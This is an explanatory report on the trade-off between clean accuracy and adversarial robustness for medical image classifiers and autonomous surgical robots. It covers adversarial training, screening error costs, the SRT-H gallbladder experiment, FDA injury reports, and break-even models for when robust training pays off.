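# Clean accuracy versus adversarial robustness in medical diagnosis and surgical robotics

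## Clean accuracy, adversarial robustness and why they conflict

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories. In medicine, the input is often an image and the category a diagnosis. The program is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with parameters that are adjusted during training until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) showed a photograph of a benign mole that one such network labelled benign with more than 99% confidence. They then added a faint pattern to the photograph, changing each pixel by at most a tiny amount. The two pictures look the same to a human, but the network labelled the second one malignant with 100% confidence.

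The added pattern looks like random noise, but Finlayson and colleagues computed it step by step to do the most damage to this network's output, and it would almost never arise by chance. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) treat resistance to deliberate changes and resistance to random disturbances as separate properties, and note that training a network for one improves the other only to a limited extent or selectively.

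An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers can train networks to resist such examples, but this usually makes the networks less accurate on ordinary images. Hospitals and makers of camera-guided surgical robots therefore have to decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

### Measuring the two kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy, which many papers call standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a given strength. The attacker may leave an input unchanged, so any input the model already misclassifies counts as an error in both measures, and robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

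A robust accuracy figure means little without its threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and by how much. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Under the most common rule, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. A budget of 8/255 allows each pixel to move by 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, about 3% of the range, which people barely notice. Robustness is only meaningful if there is some limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a plain grey square, which no classifier could label.

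Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the network and must work indirectly, for example by building a similar network, finding changes that fool it, and hoping they also fool the target. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tried both kinds of attack on three networks modelled on leading medical classifiers of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin. The budget was 0.02 on the scale of the networks' inputs.

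| Task | Clean accuracy | Under white-box attack | Under black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The melanoma network's robust accuracy is thus either 0% or 37.9%, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. The same team also tested an attack that places a conspicuous patch on the image and leaves the other pixels unchanged. A single patch works on any image, so an attacker could even stick it to a camera lens. The patch attack reduced all three networks' accuracy to below 10% without requiring access to the networks. As a control, the team pasted in patches made from real medical images, and accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%.

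Nobody can compute the robust accuracy of a realistic network exactly. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, explain that deciding whether any permitted change to an image would fool a network is an NP-hard problem, meaning roughly that no known method solves it in reasonable time for networks of normal size. Testers instead run the best attacks they have and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a weak attack sets that limit too high. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a single-step attack, but 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, list five published defences that kept between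 0% and 15% robust accuracy once other researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

Two standard tools now guard against this. AutoAttack is a fixed set of diverse attacks that need no manual tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail on it. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks published models by robust accuracy under a standard test of this kind and also lists their clean accuracy.

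### Training a network to resist attack

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's output on image x departs from the correct label y. Mądry and colleagues set a different goal, which has since become the usual definition of adversarial training:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ within ε of x of L(θ, x′, y) ]

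This involves two searches, one inside the other. The inner search looks within the budget for the altered version x′ of a training image x on which the current network's loss is highest. The outer search then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on x′. For the inner search, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which calculates the direction of change that raises the loss for each pixel, moves every pixel a small step that way, pulls any pixel that has gone too far back inside the budget, and repeats. If the inner search finds the worst case and the loss there is still small, no permitted attack can succeed. PGD isn't proven to find the worst case, so the team checked it by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks won't find a much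 worse point, but it doesn't rule out a rare one that such methods miss.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from the start. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy 45.8%. Network size was part of the difficulty. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, although the same networks learned the task well with ordinary training. Separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone, and a small network may not be able to represent it. Larger networks had higher clean and robust accuracy, but adversarial training still reduced their clean accuracy. Nine years later, Wang,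 Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still count adversarial training among the most effective defences and describe the loss of clean accuracy as persistent.

Zhang and colleagues turned the size of that cost into a setting. They began by splitting robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can get a wrong answer, into two parts that add up exactly. One part is natural error, the inputs that the network gets wrong with no attacker present. The other is boundary error, the inputs that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted change can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

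L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of D(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) stands for the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, L for the loss on the unaltered image, and D for a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first term is ordinary training. The second penalises the network whenever a small change to the image changes its output, and it takes no account of the correct label. The weight β (Zhang and colleagues wrote it as 1/λ) sets how much this steadiness counts. At β = 0 the second term disappears. As β grows, training moves the boundary away from the images, even where that means putting some of them on the wrong side. Zhang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network at ten values of β, with a budget of about 8/255. Five of them show the pattern:

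| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 11, while raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 2.4. The loss also depends on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, probably because digits are easier to tell apart.

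### Why the two goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy even when half of each training batch was ordinary images. Adding the ordinary images only traded some robustness for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, still well short of the 92.2% that ordinary training gave, and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. A shortage of data did not explain the loss. With very few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on the handwritten digits, and the loss appeared as the training set grew.

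Tsipras and colleagues then constructed an artificial problem in which no training method, however good, can avoid the conflict. Each case has a label y, either +1 or −1 with equal probability; think of these as diseased and healthy. The classifier receives two sorts of evidence:

- one reliable feature, worth +1 or −1, which agrees with the label with probability p;
- a large number d of weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a spread of 1 and a centre at η times the label, where η is small.

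With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the reliable feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. But averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean of 0.03 is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier built for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features, because together they predict the label better than the reliable feature does.

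Suppose an attacker can now move every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η. This can't change the sign of the reliable feature, because +1 becomes 0.94 at worst, but it can shift the mean of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on the average of the weak features then drops from over 99% accuracy to under 1%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

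Perhaps some cleverer mixture of the two sorts of evidence would do well on both measures? Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, so that δ is the most it gets wrong on ordinary inputs, then its robust accuracy is at most

δp / (1 − p)

The proof needs only the attacker just described. After an attack on a diseased case whose reliable feature is correct, that feature still indicates disease, but the weak features look exactly like those of a healthy case. The 5% of healthy cases whose reliable feature is wrong look the same without any attack. No classifier can tell these two groups apart, so the share of the attacked cases it labels correctly equals the share of those healthy cases it labels wrongly. To reach high clean accuracy, it must label those healthy cases correctly, and it therefore mislabels the attacked ones.

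With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the classifier gets at most 1% of ordinary inputs wrong. Its robust accuracy is highest when all of those errors fall among the 5% of cases whose reliable feature is wrong. The error rate in that group is then one in five, so under attack the classifier keeps the correct label for one in five of the other 95% of cases, and 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. In this model, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The ceiling rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches that last ceiling, because the attack cannot affect it.

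The theorem holds for every classifier, even with unlimited training data, but it requires p to be at least 0.5 and less than 1, and the budget ε to be at least 2η. If p were 1, the reliable feature alone would give perfect accuracy, so there would be no trade-off. If the budget were smaller than η, the weak features would still be positively correlated with the correct label after the attack, so a classifier could use them. The theorem therefore proves that the goals conflict for some data distributions, but it does not establish whether medical images are among them.

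Zhang and colleagues give a second example, in which the conflict arises instead because the classes lie closer together than the attacker can reach. They divide a line into stripes of width ε and alternate the correct label from stripe to stripe. A perfect classifier gets every point right, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time, and no attack changes that. Classes need not be this close together in practice, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real image classes lie far enough apart for both goals. Tsipras and colleagues themselves cite artificial problems without any conflict. In one, a classifier can be both accurate and robust given enough data. In another, a classifier with perfect clean accuracy is also perfectly robust.

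### Nonrobust features in medical images

The model of Tsipras and colleagues applies to real images only if those images contain something like its weak features. Such features are called nonrobust features. They help to predict the label, but a tiny change to the input can reverse them. Tsipras and colleagues found signs of them in a simple network that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the attacker's budget.

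In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for useful nonrobust features in five collections of medical images, using a procedure that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues devised for everyday photographs in 2019. They first trained a network in the ordinary way. For each training image that it classified correctly, they picked another class at random, altered the image within a limit of 4/255 until the network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. The resulting images would look mislabelled to a radiologist, because everything visible still belongs to the old class and only the nonrobust features agree with the new label. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

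The second network did better than guessing, which should not have happened if nonrobust features were just noise. It reached 59.2% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. It had learned to recognise pneumonia in unaltered X-rays from patterns that no radiologist would notice and that an attacker can reverse.

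The images were only 32 pixels on a side and only one type of network was tested, so the result may not fully carry over to the detailed scans that hospitals use. But it shows that medical images can contain the kind of evidence the theorem requires. These patterns carry real information about the diagnosis, so a network that learns to ignore them to become robust loses that information for every ordinary patient too.

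## What errors cost in diagnosis and surgery

If a classifier loses one point of clean accuracy, one more ordinary patient in every hundred gets a wrong answer. The harm depends on whether the classifier misses a disease, which delays treatment, or raises a false alarm, which sends a healthy person for further tests. Doctors measure these errors separately, using sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. Clean accuracy combines the two, weighted by the proportions of diseased and healthy people in the test set.

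### Missed cancers and false alarms in screening

Breast cancer screening has unusually good figures because a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading their mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard method. In the other, an AI program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and which were found before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

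Turning these percentages into numbers of women requires the prevalence, the share of women who have cancer. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. That makes about 8 per 1,000, or 800 in every 100,000 women. With a sensitivity of 80.5%, screening finds 644 of these cancers and misses 156. The other 99,200 women have no cancer, and with a specificity of 98.5%, 1,488 of them get a false alarm. Suppose now that sensitivity falls while specificity stays the same:

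| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Additional cancers missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 644 | 156 | – | 98.36% |
| 1 point | 636 | 164 | 8 | 98.35% |
| 3 points | 620 | 180 | 24 | 98.33% |
| 10 points | 564 | 236 | 80 | 98.28% |

The group without AI support had about 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women by the same calculation, and with that prevalence the additional misses would be 7, 20 and 68. Some of the gap between the groups may be chance, and some may come from tumours that the AI-supported readers found but that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than two years. Nobody knows the true prevalence, because tumours that aren't found in that time aren't counted.

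In the table, a ten-point fall in sensitivity leaves 80 more women with an undetected cancer but lowers overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. A program that classified every woman as healthy would be 99.2% accurate, better than the real screening, but would find no cancers. The same fall in accuracy can also do very different amounts of harm. A one-point fall means 1,000 more errors per 100,000 women. If they are all false alarms, 2,488 healthy women get one instead of 1,488, and no additional cancer goes undetected. But the 1,000 errors could also include missing all 644 cancers that screening now finds.

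Balanced accuracy, which Mouton and colleagues used in their study of nonrobust features, avoids part of this problem. With two classes, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the healthy majority doesn't dominate the score. But weighting the two equally implies a judgement about harm. At this prevalence, one point of sensitivity corresponds to 8 missed cancers and one point of specificity to 992 false alarms, so equal weighting means counting one missed cancer as being as bad as 124 false alarms. That ratio might be about right or far off, so it should be chosen deliberately.

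Screening programmes use several measures of performance. The review *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* examined eleven guidelines for breast screening, which together recommend 20 quality measures. All eleven use the recall rate, the share of mammograms that lead to further assessment. Ten use the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women, and seven use the interval cancer rate. Observational studies support upper limits on the recall rate, above which additional positive results do more harm than good.

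Missed cancers and false alarms harm patients in different ways. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive than those found at screening, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains, so a miss can deprive a woman of the chance of early treatment when she most needs it. False alarms cause anxiety and can lead to unnecessary invasive procedures, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, but the follow-up examination usually shows whether the woman has cancer.

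All these figures describe radiologists and software working together. If a more robust but less sensitive program replaced the one used in MASAI, radiologists would catch some of its additional misses, because at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. They would probably not catch all of them, because the program influences where radiologists look and how many read each mammogram. AI support raised sensitivity by 6.7 percentage points in the trial, so a ten-point loss across the whole process would more than cancel that gain.

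### Why surgical errors differ in kind

A wrong diagnosis often leaves time for a correction. A second examination can clear the healthy woman, and the next round of screening may catch the missed tumour, although late. Surgical errors can do irreversible damage. Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, list typical cases. In gallbladder surgery, an instrument at the wrong angle can tear the liver and make it bleed, and a gripper that squeezes too hard can perforate the gallbladder wall, which may lead to an abscess. When a surgeon joins two vessels, a needle that overshoots can puncture one of them.

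These injuries also happen soon after the error. Yasar and Alemzadeh built a monitor to detect unsafe movements by a surgical robot as they happen. On a simulated task of moving blocks, it detected the effects of accidental or malicious faults within an average window of 1.7 seconds. For human errors in suturing, the window was 57 milliseconds. A surgeon supervising a moving blade can't stop to ask a colleague, as a radiologist can when they doubt a program's answer.

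The third difference is that errors can compound when a robot moves on its own. Such a robot follows a policy, a learned function that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. A classifier's misreading of one mammogram does not affect the next patient's mammogram, but a robot's poor movement changes its next camera image. If a gripper closes slightly to the left of its target and pushes the tissue aside, the next image may show a scene that is rare in the training data. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong as well, and the robot can drift further from the situations it has learned to handle.

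Even without drift, small failure rates add up over a long procedure. Take an operation with 17 steps, and assume that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the earlier ones went. The chance that all of them succeed is p multiplied by itself 17 times, or p¹⁷:

| Success per step | Success over all 17 steps |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.3% |
| 99% | 84.3% |
| 98% | 70.9% |
| 95% | 41.8% |

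If the robot's success rate per step drops from 99% to 98%, its success rate over the whole procedure drops by more than 13 percentage points. To complete 99% of procedures, it would have to succeed at 99.94% of its steps.

Real steps aren't independent. A badly placed first clip can leave too little room for the second, so the true figure is worse than the one in the table. A robot that detects and repairs its mistakes does better. If it makes mistakes on 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five of those mistakes, 99% of its steps still end well. This only works for mistakes it can repair, such as a missed grasp, and not for a cut through the wrong tube.

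### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics*, describes a system that relies heavily on this kind of recovery. The system controls a da Vinci robot, a widely used surgical machine that a surgeon normally operates by hand from a console. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, every three seconds the system's upper level takes the five latest frames from the endoscope, the camera that looks into the body, and produces a short instruction in English. The instruction is either the next task or a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower level combines the instruction with the camera images to generate about two seconds of movement.

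The robot learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, recorded over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. In some, the assistants deliberately started from a bad position and showed how to recover. The demonstrations cover 17 tasks, in which the robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube (usually the duct that carries bile) and cuts it, then does the same to a second tube (usually the artery). It returns to its starting position after every clip and cut.

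Kim and colleagues then tested the system on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It completed all 17 tasks on each one without human correction, although people loaded clips and changed tools while it paused. Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* reports that each operation took about five minutes and included six self-corrections on average. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon but moved more smoothly.

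The self-corrections probably explain much of the success. The upper level chose the right next task 97% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, a five-minute operation involves about 100 decisions, and if every wrong one had ruined the operation, fewer than 5% of operations would have succeeded. Most wrong instructions presumably did little harm before the next one replaced them. The team's *SRT-H* project page (2025) similarly argues that longer procedures are more likely to fail, and that because every learned system makes mistakes, it has to be able to recover from small ones.

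Eight successes out of eight is also a small sample. A robot with a true success rate of 69% would manage eight in a row about one time in twenty, so the experiment can't rule out a failure rate of about 30%, which no hospital would accept. The conditions were favourable too. The 17 tasks listed by Hansen and colleagues don't include cutting the gallbladder from the liver or removing it, although Newser reported that the robot did both. A person dissected the tissue to expose the duct and artery before the robot began clipping and cutting. For the training data, the team kept the endoscope in a fixed position and excluded about 10% of the organs because the duct and artery crossed or the artery branched. In live surgery, patients bleed and breathe, and surgeons also have to treat those with unusual arteries.

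### What surgical robots do on their own today

Surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, describes SRT-H as preclinical and notes that on da Vinci systems the surgeon controls both the camera and the instruments. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial surgical robots at Level 0 on the usual scale, meaning no autonomy. Almost a quarter of operations in the United States nonetheless involve a robot, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025).

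Systems that assist with narrower jobs are closer to clinical use. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that automatically adjusted the surgeon's camera view throughout complete operations on living subjects. A poor camera view is usually easier to correct than a poor cut, so the camera is a sensible place to start. But general-purpose robot models have done badly at surgical work. In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) further trained four such models from 2024 and 2025 on simulated surgical tasks. The best model picked up gauze and placed it on a bleeding site in 2% of attempts.

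The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, is preparing for more autonomous robots. *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announces an FDA workshop, scheduled for 2 and 3 December 2026, on the benefits and risks of autonomous and remotely operated robots. For now, a classifier's errors in the operating room mostly affect patients through surgeons who rely on its output.

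### Reported injuries

Reuters examined reports of such injuries in an investigation that Tuoi Tre News published as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the device's roughly three years on the market without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In 2021 Acclarent, the company that sold the device, announced that its software would use machine learning. Since then, the FDA has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people. Most of the injuries allegedly occurred after the system showed an instrument in the wrong position. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage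 to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before building it into the device. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the device but did not design or make it. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims.

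The investigation also covers diagnostic devices. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all sixteen and concluded that its device had missed one event. Another report alleged that prenatal ultrasound software mislabelled fetal body parts, but mentioned no harm to a patient. Altogether, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

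These reports show that people have been hurt in operations that used such devices, and that some surgeons and patients blame the software. The FDA warns that the reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident twice and can't establish blame on their own. Because they don't count the operations that went well, they also can't show how often the AI errs, and the rise in reports about TruDi could partly reflect wider use of the device or greater willingness to report problems. Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence because a recall follows from a recognised defect, though the defect need not lie in the AI. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

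None of the cases Reuters describes involves an attacker. That fits the view that ordinary errors are the main danger, but it is weak evidence about attacks because an altered image can look normal to a doctor. A hospital that didn't suspect tampering would probably record a successful attack as an ordinary misdiagnosis.

### Probability, severity and deliberate attacks

Manufacturers weigh such harms using ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A manufacturer works out how its device could hurt someone, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the results with criteria it set beforehand. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the design, adds a safeguard or warns users, and then estimates the remaining risk. According to RegDesk, a regulatory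 consultancy, the FDA applies a version of this approach with five categories of severity, from negligible, such as temporary discomfort, to catastrophic, which means death.

The method suits ordinary errors because trials can supply the probabilities. In the screening example, a woman's chance of having a cancer that screening misses is 156 in 100,000, and a trial could measure how much a new program changes that number. Rare harms are harder to estimate, but more data will improve the estimate as long as future patients resemble past ones.

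An attacker breaks that condition by looking for a program's weakness and exploiting it, whereas a weakness in the program doesn't make ordinary mammograms harder to read. No amount of data on the ordinary errors of the networks that Finlayson and colleagues attacked would have predicted their complete failure under a white-box attack. The number of attacks can also jump from none to many once someone publishes a method or finds a way to profit from it. Ordinary errors are scattered among patients, but one attacker with an adversarial patch could cause the same failure in every hospital that uses the program. Attackers can also partly choose how severe an error is. Someone able to alter a surgical robot's camera images, for example, could wait for the moment of a cut.

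The FDA accepts much of this. In cybersecurity guidance quoted in the *Complete guide to FDA cybersecurity risk assessment*, it says that past data can't be used to quantify how likely an incident is, and it treats security risk and safety risk as "distinct but connected processes". For devices already on the market, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, together with the severity of the harm to patients.

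Engineers can test whether a weakness is exploitable, but the test doesn't measure how often anyone will exploit it. Even an easily exploited weakness may attract no attackers. A hospital choosing between an accurate model and a robust one can therefore measure how much accuracy it would lose with the robust model, but it doesn't know how many attacks to expect. It can still calculate the break-even attack rate, the share of inputs that someone would have to attack before the robust model had the lower expected harm, and judge whether attacks could plausibly become that common.

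## The case for putting clean accuracy first

Most inputs to a medical classifier come from patients whom nobody is attacking. If a hospital replaces an accurate classifier with a robust one, these patients face a slightly higher risk of a wrong answer. The robust classifier helps only when someone has altered a patient's image and it correctly classifies an altered image that the accurate one would get wrong, so if no attack ever comes, the extra errors harm patients without any benefit.

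Some leading researchers on adversarial training accept this reasoning under certain conditions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences that Mądry and Tsipras helped to write, asks developers always to report clean accuracy. It adds that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if an attack is very unlikely and an error on an attacked input would have minor consequences. Because both conditions must hold, the remark doesn't cover a rare attack that could kill someone.

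Many developers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, write that practitioners are reluctant to adopt robust models because they lose too much clean accuracy. This is an impression of the field, not a survey result, and the reluctance may have other causes. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite a sample of 28 companies, of which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. They also note that most practitioners know little about adversarial attacks, so some have probably never weighed the trade-off. Lechner and colleagues did weigh it on three robot learning and driving tasks, and found that even with newer training techniques, the lost accuracy outweighed the gain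 in robustness.

### The cost model of Raff, Benaroch and Farris

How unlikely does an attack have to be before clean accuracy should win? Raff and colleagues answer this by comparing the expected cost of errors under each model. They use five quantities:

- A, the clean accuracy of the standard model;
- z, the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up, so that its own clean accuracy is A − z;
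- p, the share of all inputs that attackers have altered;
- c_n, the cost of an error on an ordinary input;
- c_a, the cost of an error on an attacked input.

The costs can be in money, years of life or anything else, as long as both use the same unit. Raff and colleagues also make two simplifying assumptions. Every attack on the standard model succeeds, and no attack has any effect on the robust model, which is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. The expected cost per input is then:

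standard model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

In each line, the first term covers ordinary inputs and the second covers attacked ones. Each term multiplies the share of such inputs by the error rate on them and the cost of an error. The robust model is the better choice if its line comes to less. Subtracting the cost of the standard model's ordinary errors from both lines and rearranging leaves

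c_n(1 − p)z < c_a p(A − z)

The left side is the cost of the additional errors on ordinary patients, and the right side is the saving on attacked ones. If both kinds of error cost the same, c_n and c_a cancel. Multiplying out the brackets then puts −pz on both sides, and removing it gives

z < pA

The robust model therefore pays for itself only if it loses less clean accuracy than the attacked share times the standard model's accuracy. (The paper's own equation for unequal costs lacks a z, but its result for equal costs is correct.)

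Raff and colleagues give the example of a standard model with 95% clean accuracy when 1% of inputs are attacks. To match it, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 points, so it needs a clean accuracy of at least 94.05%. Out of 10,000 inputs, the standard model gets all 100 attacked ones wrong and 5% of the other 9,900, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model that is right 94.05% of the time makes the same number.

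Robust training costs money too. Raff and colleagues estimate that it can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. If the robust model in the example has a clean accuracy of 94.5%, it prevents 0.45 errors per 100 inputs. To be worthwhile, the additional training must therefore cost less per input than 0.45% of the cost of one error. The cost per input is much lower for a program that reads millions of mammograms than for a hospital that trains a model for its own few thousand patients. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

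### The general break-even condition

Their second assumption is far too generous to robust models. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but under attack it was right only 45.8% of the time. A realistic model needs two more quantities: r, the robust model's accuracy on attacked inputs, and s, the standard model's accuracy on the same attacked inputs. The expected costs become:

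standard model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p(1 − s)

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − r)

The same subtraction shows that the robust model is cheaper when

c_n(1 − p)z < c_a p(r − s)

and if r is greater than s, dividing gives the general condition:

p/(1 − p) > (c_n/c_a) × z/(r − s)

The left side is the number of attacked inputs for every ordinary one, which nearly equals p when attacks are rare. The fraction z/(r − s) is the number of points of clean accuracy lost for each point gained under attack. The fraction c_n/c_a adjusts for how much worse an error on an attacked input is than one on an ordinary input. When s = 0, r = A − z and c_n = c_a, the inequality reduces to the earlier condition, z < pA.

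On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy, so z is 7.9 points. Under the assumptions of Raff and colleagues, the robust network would match the standard network's overall accuracy once attackers altered 8.3% of images. That threshold rises to about 15% if we use the robust network's measured accuracy under attack and assume that the standard network gets every attacked image wrong. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) derived the same condition for when all errors are weighted equally, and put the threshold for these networks at about 17%. If the standard network still gets some attacked images right, the threshold rises, because the robust network then has a smaller advantage under attack.

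The condition also applies to each further step towards robustness. In the TRADES experiments of Zhang and colleagues, raising the weight on robustness, β, from 0.1 to 0.2 is worthwhile once attackers alter about 14% of images, but raising it from 2 to 5 is worthwhile only above 59%. Samsinger and colleagues found a similar pattern with another training method. The standard network was best when attackers altered less than about 10% of images, a mildly robust one was best between 10% and 30%, and the version the method's developers recommended was best only above 30%. So even someone who expects a fair number of attacks has little reason to choose the most robust model available.

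*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a comparison with a lower break-even rate, 7.1%. That figure comes from a ten-step attack, and it would rise if a stronger attack hurt the robust model more than the standard one. These rates all assume that errors are equally harmful and come from everyday photographs, so they don't transfer directly to hospitals. They do show how common attacks must be to justify a robust model that loses several points of clean accuracy.

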